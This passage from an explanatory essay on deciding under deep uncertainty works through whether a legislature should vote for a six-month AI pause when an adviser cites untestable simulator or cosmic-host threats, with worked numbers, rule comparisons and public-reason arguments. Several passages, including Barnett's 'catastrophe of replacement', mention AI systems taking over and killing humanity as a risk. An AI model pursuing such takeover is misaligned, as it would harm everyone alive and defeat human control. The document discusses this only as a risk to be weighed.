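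The same can happen with the pause. Suppose a member thinks that the simulators' leaning could be anywhere from 20 percentage points against delay to 20 points against haste. With the earlier figures of a 20% chance that we are in a simulation and a one-in-ten chance that its simulators act on the pace of AI, the pause changes the chance of a shutdown by up to 0.4 percentage points in either direction. At an initial AI risk of 20%, its effect on expected life ranges from a loss of about 3.7 years to a gain of 5.2, so she can't say whether pausing is better. At an initial risk of 50%, the pause gains 24 to 30 years, so it is better across the whole range.

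She could instead settle on a single probability and maximise expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the right response. This method always gives an answer, or at least a tie, but when the evidence doesn't favour one number over another, the answer may depend on an arbitrary choice of probability.

### Choosing without a ranking

Maximality is a permissive rule for imprecise probabilities. It lets a person choose any option unless another is better according to every probability function in the set. The rule allows either donation and, at an initial risk of 20%, either vote. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better overall, but points out some drawbacks.

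One of them involves two bets. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the claim's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, each bet taken alone might be good or bad. The rule therefore permits someone to refuse the first and then the second, and so give up a guaranteed $5.

A stricter rule chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It recommends the wish, because 6 is higher than −60. Mogensen objects that rationality can't require such extreme pessimism, and notes that the rule can lead people to pay to avoid free information.

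Suppose a $4 ticket pays $10 if a fair coin has landed heads, so buying it is worth a dollar on average. Someone offers to tell you whether the coin "matches" an unrelated statement, meaning that the coin is heads and the statement is true, or the coin is tails and the statement is false. You have no idea how probable the statement is. If you hear "match", the probability of heads becomes the probability of the statement, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Under a rule that judges the ticket by the least favorable probability, you would now expect to lose $4, so you would refuse it. You would also refuse it if you heard "no match". Following the rule, you would therefore pay up to a dollar not to hear the answer, and legislators who followed it might likewise pay to avoid hearing from the adviser.

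### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Kollin and colleagues propose a third approach, called bracketing, which leaves out the effects we are clueless about. In the bottom-up version, we set aside each person for whom we can't say which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else. In the charity example, this removes future generations and leaves 10 units against 1, so the donor should buy the nets.

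The bottom-up version can lead us to choose a policy that is certain to do much less good. Suppose policy A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, and nobody has any idea which. Policy B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to whichever of the other two would get nothing under A. B is certain to do more good, with a total of 20 units compared with 11. But we can't say which policy is better for Bob or for Carol, so we set both aside and choose A because it gives Ann 1 unit.

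Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so B wins. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the bottom-up version as a "person-centered" response to cluelessness. Both versions can rank options in a circle, but Kollin and colleagues describe a way to apply them to a series of choices so that no one can exploit this.

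Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to improve the far future. Its defenders must say how to treat people who will exist only if we choose a particular option. If not existing counts as zero wellbeing, each happy future person has a clear interest in the option that creates her. Bracketing then can't set these people aside one by one, and the total effect may be as unclear as before. Kollin and colleagues suggest bracketing regions of space and time instead of people.

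Bracketing by person can remove the race for galaxies from the adviser's argument, but the simulators still matter, because shutting us down would kill people alive today. At an initial risk of 20%, the comparison is unclear for the average person, so the bottom-up version sets her aside. It keeps a healthy 20-year-old, who is unlikely to die while waiting and gains about 15 years from the pause, far more than the simulators could change. It also keeps a patient who will die within six months without new medicine, for whom the pause is clearly worse. It is hard to see why a legislature should decide for the sake of these two groups and ignore everyone in between.

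Kollin and colleagues mention that one could instead bracket states of the world. The members could then set aside every state that contains simulators and vote on ordinary grounds. This resembles the rule of ignoring improbable states, and some versions of that rule led to circular preferences.

### Barnett's case for the near term

Matthew Barnett defends a focus on people alive now in his January 2026 essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He notes that experts on housing policy still disagree about a policy's effects over the next 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. He argues that claims about an AI policy's effects over billions of years are therefore not credible and don't justify imposing large, concrete harms on living people. He expects faster AI to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity.

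Barnett also denies that an AI takeover would waste the cosmos in the way Bostrom's astronomical waste argument assumes. An asteroid that killed us might leave nobody to settle the stars, but AIs that killed us would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the eight billion people alive but not for the whole future. If so, we should weigh those eight billion lives against the lives that faster progress would save.

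He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people would die in that decade. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 620 million, but his conclusion still follows, since a one-point cut in the risk would save only 80 million of eight billion people in expectation. By the same count, at most about 31 million people would die because of a six-month pause, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.4 points. The baseline pause meets that threshold, since it cuts a 20% risk by about one point. Bostrom's model gave a closer result partly because its yearly death rate, 2.5%, is about three times the real one. Barnett would reject the one-point estimate, because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

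Charlie Guthmann replied under the essay that Barnett can't "claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed". He said that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval, and that many health problems persist even though people know how to avoid them. He also thinks some distant outcomes are predictable. An observer five million years ago couldn't have foreseen the details of human history, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees.

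Barnett says he relies on near-term benefits because they are easier to predict, so the charge is only partly fair to his medical argument. It is more damaging to his replacement argument, where he makes extinction look less bad by predicting that AIs would build a lasting civilisation of real value. That outcome is as distant and uncertain as anything he rejects. Toby Tremlett pointed out that extinction might not leave any successors, because people could misuse AI to make a bioweapon before AIs could keep the power stations running.

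Another commenter, Denkenberger, argued that a future under AIs is very unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one under humans, so a takeover would still matter enormously in the long run. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger replied that if 10²³ future lives are at stake and humans have even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently, the expected number of lives affected is still 100 trillion.

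That reply shows how hard it is to dismiss large numbers by calling the future uncertain, but it doesn't show whether those numbers favor delay. Denkenberger says that most people expect AIs to use the universe worse than we would, while some expect them to use it better. If we can't weigh the reasons for each view, the 100 trillion lives could count for or against delay. Barnett then has a case for setting them aside, but that case relies on bracketing and has all its difficulties.

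### Whether waiting helps us learn

Members who can't weigh the reasons might vote for the pause so they can study them. DiGiovanni mentions saving resources until our situation is clearer as one of the few strategies that might survive his argument. But information is valuable only if it could change a decision and reaches people who can still act on it.

Suppose the simulators' leaning is equally likely to be 20 points in either direction, the initial risk is 20%, and the members expect to face the same choice again. Without knowing the direction, they should choose the pause, which adds about nine months to expected life. If they knew it, they would pause only when it was safe, and the average gain would be about 2.6 years, nearly two years more per person. A study with only a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding the answer would therefore add about a week per person on average.

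The members also cannot avoid the risk by waiting. If simulators punish delay, pausing development to find out is already dangerous. Postponing the vote lets development continue, which simulators who oppose development would punish.

Barnett doubts that a pause would teach us much even about ordinary risks. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. That is a good point about failures society can survive, such as plane crashes, but an AI that took over might leave nobody to correct the mistake. Another commenter, titotal, added that people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast, so learning from use could be a reason to go more slowly.

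*Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally describes one benefit of exploring that ordinary calculations leave out. Its standard agents value an experiment only for what it could tell them about possibilities they have already thought of, even if surprises have repeatedly forced them to change their minds. A more modest agent also gives some probability to discovering something she hasn't thought of. A member who reasons this way has an extra reason to explore, but exploring could mean building and testing systems as easily as pausing.

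More time and superintelligence would help with different premises.

| Premise | What more time could add | What superintelligence could add |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a perfectly hidden simulation | No evidence, though perhaps better arguments | No evidence, though perhaps a better starting probability |
| Other civilisations are spreading | Better surveys of the sky, which could find slow expansion | Better instruments, but still little warning of expansion at nearly the speed of light |
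| Our choices matter acausally | More philosophical debate | Possibly a better decision theory and better models of distant agents |

A superintelligence looks more useful for the last premise, but the members can't consult one without building it. Bostrom recommends, on mundane grounds, a pause between building a system and fully deploying it. Such a pause might let the members get some of the system's advice before taking the full risk of deployment. This is a reason to pause late, provided that the undeployed system is safe enough to question and its answers can be trusted.

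### A wiser stage may not act on the answer

Leaving these matters to our better-informed successors also assumes that they will act on what they learn. In discussing the norms of the cosmic host, Bostrom suggests that we could keep our options open until we know more, but warns that a later stage of civilisation might not be disposed to follow those norms. In that case, what we decide now could matter to the host, especially whether we steer towards successors who would follow them.

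Better-informed successors should be more likely to follow the norms if doing so is simply prudent, but if it takes moral motivation, greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will. Bostrom adds that some prudential reasons may depend on ignorance. People who don't know whether they will be strong or weak have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak. A superintelligence that found out it was strong might lose that reason.

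A legislature that pauses AI development in order to learn could likewise commit itself in advance, for example by writing into the bill which findings would end the pause and which would extend it. Otherwise a later majority could ignore the findings.

### A limited share for each worldview

Members could also stop trying to combine every consideration into a single total. In the "moral parliament" that Bostrom mentioned when defending his timing model, each worldview could have a share of influence equal to its probability, however much would be at stake if it were true.

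Suppose a member gives 99% probability to a worldview on which the pause does 40 units of good and 1% to one on which it does a million units of harm. Multiplying each probability by the stakes gives a total of about −9,960 units, so the second worldview decides the member's vote. If each worldview instead has a fixed share of influence equal to its probability, the second gets 1% however large the harm, and an adviser can't gain influence by claiming higher stakes.

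A worldview with a small share of the seats can still influence the outcome, even though the bill must either pass or fail, because the delegates can bargain. Those who fear that a permanent ban would anger the cosmic host might drop their opposition in return for a clause that ends the pause automatically after six months. Supporters of a short pause would lose very little by agreeing. If bargaining fails, the delegates could take a majority vote, which gives the smallest delegations no power, or draw lots in proportion to the seats, which gives a worldview with 1% of the seats a one in a hundred chance of deciding national policy.

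The shares are hard to justify. If every worldview had one seat, the adviser could divide the claim about simulators into ten versions and get ten seats. Allocating seats in proportion to probability prevents this, but it requires the probabilities that the members couldn't agree on or state precisely.

They also have to decide what counts as a worldview. If "simulators would punish delay" is a separate worldview, its influence has a limit. If it is only a factual claim, every delegate who maximises expected value has to include it in her calculation, and a large enough threat can determine how the whole parliament votes. Someone has to decide this before the debate starts, and the adviser will want to know the reasons.

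## Make the decision: a six-month pause worked through

Each member has one vote on Friday, however many rules she has considered. The case below applies each rule to the same decision, using invented numbers.

Let one unit be the value of a good outcome for everyone alive. Suppose the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 0.010 units. About 31 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, die during the six months. If all of them would otherwise have shared in the good outcome, the delay loses 0.004 units. On ordinary grounds, the pause is therefore worth a net 0.006 units.

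The adviser argues against it. The members give a probability of 0.2 to the premise that powerful beings run our world. If the premise is true, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pause changes what those beings do, and the change would cost a million units. The expected loss is

0.2 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.2,

which is about 33 times the benefit of the pause. A member who simply maximises expected value votes against it.

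A million units is a million times everything the eight billion people now alive stand to gain. They would lose at most one unit if the simulation were switched off, so the adviser must mean something much worse, such as endless torment or losses in other worlds.

### The same vote under each rule

A positive number in the third column means that the pause goes ahead.

| Rule | Effect of the argument | Value of the pause | What the verdict depends on |
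|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary considerations only | None | +0.006 | Whether the pause cuts the risk by more than 0.4 points |
| Plain expected value | −0.2 | −0.194 | Whether the stake is above 30,000 units |
| A 1% chance that the argument is sound, and no effect otherwise | −0.002 | +0.004 | Whether that chance is above 3% |
| The same, with a stake a thousand times larger | −2 | −1.994 | Whether the stake is above 3 million units |
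| No loss counts for more than 100 units | −0.00002 | +0.00598 | Whether the cap is above 30,000 units |
| Ignore chances below one in a million | None | +0.006 | Whether the threshold is above 2 in 10 million |
| The same, with ten similar arguments pooled | −2 | −1.994 | How many arguments the members count together |
| 51% odds that the beings oppose delay, 49% that they favour it | −0.004 | +0.002 | Whether the odds of opposition are above 51.5% |
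| Odds of opposition anywhere from 45% to 55% | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.014 to +0.026 | Whether the range extends past 51.5% |

Some of these verdicts are fragile because they depend on differences in probability that nobody can judge, such as whether an argument about simulators has a 1% or a 3% chance of being sound, or whether the odds about the simulators' wishes are 51% or 52%. The result is less sensitive to the cap, which would have to be 300 times higher to change it. Members who count only people now alive also have a reason to set a low cap, since even a punishment ten times as bad as losing the good outcome would be a loss of ten units.

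The threshold works only if the members consider the argument by itself. Its probability is 2 in 10 million, so five such arguments together reach one in a million and ten exceed it. Pooling them is reasonable if all ten oppose the pause for separate reasons. If five favour the pause, the two sides cancel out and the members are back at 0.006.

The odds in the last two rows could describe uncertainty about what a single being wants or disagreement among many. Bostrom allows that the cosmic host might be fully unified, have members who work against one another, or fall somewhere in between. He also compares it to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would refuse to inject a serum that guarantees it. Such a host might have a firm preference about the pause and still not act on it.

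A majority of the moral parliament also votes for the pause, as long as belief in the simulators counts as a worldview with 20% of the seats rather than as a factual claim.

It is more useful to work out what the adviser needs in order to win than to count the rows for and against, because someone could always add another rule. If the members apply both the 1% chance of soundness and the 51% odds, the argument is worth −0.00004, and the stake has to be above 150 million units to reverse the vote. They should combine the two only if the 1% doesn't already include their doubts about what the beings want. The adviser has offered no reason for a stake of that size. On these numbers, a member can reasonably vote for the pause, and she should worry more about whether it would cut the risk by one percentage point. If it cut the risk by two points, the odds of opposition would have to reach 54% to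 defeat it. If it cut the risk by only 0.3 points, she should vote against it even if she ignores the argument about simulators.

### Whether officials may use such a premise

An investor can stake her own money on a belief that nobody shares, but a legislature that acts on the adviser's premise forces companies to stop work, or exposes the public to greater risk, for a reason most people reject or cannot assess.

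Many political philosophers think it may not do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the idea of public reason is that rules must be justifiable to everyone they are meant to govern. One defence is that we fail to respect people, and treat them as mere means, if we coerce them on grounds they could not reasonably accept. John Rawls, whose version is the most influential, asks citizens to rely on "plain truths now widely accepted, or available, to citizens generally", including uncontroversial science. He asks more of judges, officials and candidates than of ordinary citizens, but the duty is moral, not legal, for all of them.

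The simulation hypothesis fails Rawls's test, and the claim that six months of safety work cuts the risk by one percentage point may fail it too, since Rawls excludes even elaborate economic theories when experts dispute them. A strict reading of the test would leave the members with very little to discuss. Critics call this problem incompleteness, meaning that public reason may give no answer to an important question, or several answers with no way to choose among them.

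Rawls applies the requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. On other questions, legislators may vote according to their wider beliefs. It is unclear whether a six-month pause is one of these other questions, and some critics doubt that anyone can separate the two groups, since almost everything a government does affects people's rights or resources.

His "wide view" is easier to apply. Officials may bring religious or philosophical doctrines into a debate at any time if they also give adequate public reasons later. A member may talk about simulators as long as she could defend her vote without them. If she accepts that ordinary considerations favour the pause by 0.006, she cannot vote against it because of the adviser's −0.2. She could still oppose it because delay would lead to deaths, but only if she sincerely thinks that reason is sufficient.

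Other philosophers, called convergence theorists, don't require shared reasons. If one member supports the pause because it gives researchers time, and another because she believes simulators favour delay, the law is justified to both. This helps the adviser less than it seems to, because citizens who give simulators no weight still need a sufficient reason of their own.

It also matters which citizens we have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes how theorists imagine a person with better information and reasoning, to find reasons that apply to her even if she can't see them. Joseph Raz and David Enoch object to this. Some people as they are will reject even laws against racial discrimination, but if we improve them a great deal, we are no longer justifying the law to anyone real. Most people would dismiss the adviser's premise on first hearing,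 but some of them might give it a 20% probability after a month with the literature, as several philosophers have. Whether the premise counts as public then depends on how much study we imagine people doing.

Steven Wall and others argue that public reason defeats itself, because many reasonable people reject it. Defenders can reply that the principle restricts the use of power but isn't itself a use of power. A more troubling objection is that the excluded claim might be true. If a pause really would provoke the simulators, having good grounds for ignoring the danger won't help citizens. Defenders point out that courts exclude hearsay even though they want true verdicts. This reply works if the excluded material tends to mislead, and a threat is at least as likely to mislead as hearsay when nobody can establish whether it counts for or against a pause.

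Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion by a more practical route. They consider the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject it, and a government that acted on it would impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies must already carry out for major regulations, plus spending whatever citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. For example, if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

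The adviser's threat is small by this method. Shulman and Thornley value an American life at $11.8 million. A chance of 2 in 10 million that simulators kill all 330 million Americans amounts to 66 expected deaths, or about $780 million. On the same scale, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $39 trillion, and the deaths during the pause cost about $16 trillion. The method was designed for smaller risks than these, but the threat is so much smaller than the other two amounts that even a large error wouldn't change the comparison. The adviser's million units drop out of the calculation because the method values avoiding a danger at what people would pay, which can't exceed what they have.

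Willingness to pay and public reason can still give different answers. If most citizens came to fear the simulators, cost-benefit analysis would count their fear, but Rawls would exclude it as long as other reasonable citizens rejected the premise.

Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the far future to accept this compromise both privately and publicly, so that they don't lobby quietly for more. They can still campaign to change voters' minds, as Shulman and Thornley confirmed in a forum exchange, *There are clear moral objections against pursuing democratically unacceptable policies*. A commenter there observed that representatives may sometimes be right to defy public opinion, for instance to protect the climate. But voters can eventually judge whether a climate law worked, while they will never learn whether a vote appeased the simulators. A representative who defies voters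 to appease the simulators is therefore asking for trust that no later evidence could justify.

### Which choices can be undone

When members are unsure, it seems sensible to choose the option they can reverse. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the standard argument, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed in 1974. If a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently after learning more has extra value. A calculation that treats the decision as a single event leaves this value out.

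Suppose a test during the pause would catch half of all unsafe systems, and researchers could repair the ones it caught. At an initial risk of 20%, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 80% to 90%. That gain is worth 0.1 units, 25 times the loss from the delay.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning that not every delay is an option in this sense. The person waiting needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what she can lose while waiting, and a later decision whose outcome isn't already settled. For the legislature, this means a law that lets development restart, a pause of fixed length, and a vote scheduled for when the findings are available.

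In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later, but he warns that any choice may carry a risk of irreversible harm. In *Irreversibility* (2010), he adds that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. The word can mean a loss of flexibility or the loss of something unique. Launching an uncontrollable superintelligence would be irreversible in both senses. The death of a patient waiting for a cure is irreversible only in the second sense, because the legislature can still change course.

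It would lose that freedom if the pause became permanent. With an 80% chance of a good outcome after launch, a permanent ban loses nearly 0.8 units, even after allowing for the ordinary lives that people would go on living. A chance of more than about 0.8% that the pause never ends would therefore cancel its benefit of 0.006 units, so the members would do better to spend Thursday evening on the expiry clause than on the simulators.

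An end date alone may not end the pause. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. A legislature could likewise extend the pause each time the end date arrived, even if nobody changed their mind, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. He expects the risk of repeated extensions to be greater when a pause results from a political movement against AI than when officials adopt it for practical reasons. A law that expires unless legislators renew it is safer than one that continues until they repeal it, though a determined majority could still renew it indefinitely.

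There are also alternatives to stopping. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms early enough to limit the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, the best course is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Like Barnett's case for learning from use, both proposals depend on early failures being small enough to survive.

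Untestable premises can make any option look irreversible, because someone can always imagine beings who would punish a single vote forever. Here too, the members should ask what mechanism would make the option irreversible.

### When an argument suits its sponsor

An adviser who works for an AI company has an obvious reason to dislike a pause. Bostrom notes that some people may want superintelligence sooner for glory, profit or influence. A company that has fallen behind may want a pause for equally selfish reasons, and so may a campaigner who has staked a career on one.

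In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver claims that donating to the opera is best for that too. This is possible but unlikely, because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the standards are related. Oliver more likely makes this claim because he loves opera.

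The coincidence is less suspicious when there are only two options. If arguments about simulators, aliens and distant agents were as likely to favour a pause as to oppose it, all three would match the sponsor's interest by chance one time in eight. Ten arguments would all match one time in 1,024. A precise recommendation is also more suspicious than a vague one. If an adviser concludes that the cosmic host would tolerate a 14-day wait but not a 60-day one, and the company had already planned to wait 14 days, the adviser should have to explain how anyone could know that.

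Lewis suggests looking for conclusions that stay the same when the reasons change. When the members objected, the adviser replaced simulators with aliens and still opposed the pause. Another sign is that the sponsor stops investigating once the desired answer appears. Which belief came first also matters. If nearly everyone who thinks simulators oppose delay was already against pauses, the argument probably persuaded few of them.

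A sponsor who sincerely fears that delay will anger the simulators should also object to other policies that may slow AI down. Bostrom points out that these include chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. The sponsor should also be alarmed when the company postpones its own products for commercial reasons.

This affects how much the members should rely on the sponsor's numbers, but it doesn't refute the argument, since a biased person can be right. Suppose the adviser reports a 54% chance that the beings oppose delay. Taken at face value, this is worth −0.016 and reverses the vote. But a member might think the adviser is equally likely to be impartial or a partisan who would have reported opposition whatever the research showed. An impartial adviser would report opposition only about half the time, so after hearing the report she should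 put the chance that the adviser is partisan at two thirds. A partisan's report is no evidence either way, so in that case the probability stays at 50%. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their chances, gives about 51.3%. The argument is now worth about −0.005, which is too little to reverse the vote for the pause.

Honest people can produce a similar distortion. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy. If ten companies estimate the danger honestly but imperfectly, and any of them can launch, the most optimistic company tends to launch first. The members should be especially wary of an untestable argument used to justify one of those companies going first.

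The table contains verdicts for and against the pause, so a member who chooses her rule after reading it can pick one that gives the answer she already wanted. She can guard against this by choosing the rule first, then applying it to an equally strange argument on the other side.

### What to put in the written record

A later reader should be able to see how the members reached their decision and where they might have gone wrong. The record should therefore contain:

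- the verdict on ordinary grounds alone, its margin, and the estimate most likely to reverse it;
- each untestable argument on its four lines (premise, mechanism, direction and reversal);
- the source of the claimed stake, and the stake at which the verdict changes;
- the rule that the members used, the date on which they chose it, and the verdicts that other rules would have given;
- the probability they compared with any threshold, and the other arguments they pooled with it;
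- the best opposing story, and their reasons for thinking it more or less likely;
- the public reasons for the decision, and whether those would have been enough without the untestable premise;
- the people who bear the cost, including those likely to die during a delay;
- the date on which the pause ends, the findings that would shorten or extend it, and the estimated chance that it becomes permanent;
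- the name of whoever proposed each argument, what they stand to gain, what they believed beforehand, and which arguments they considered and dropped.
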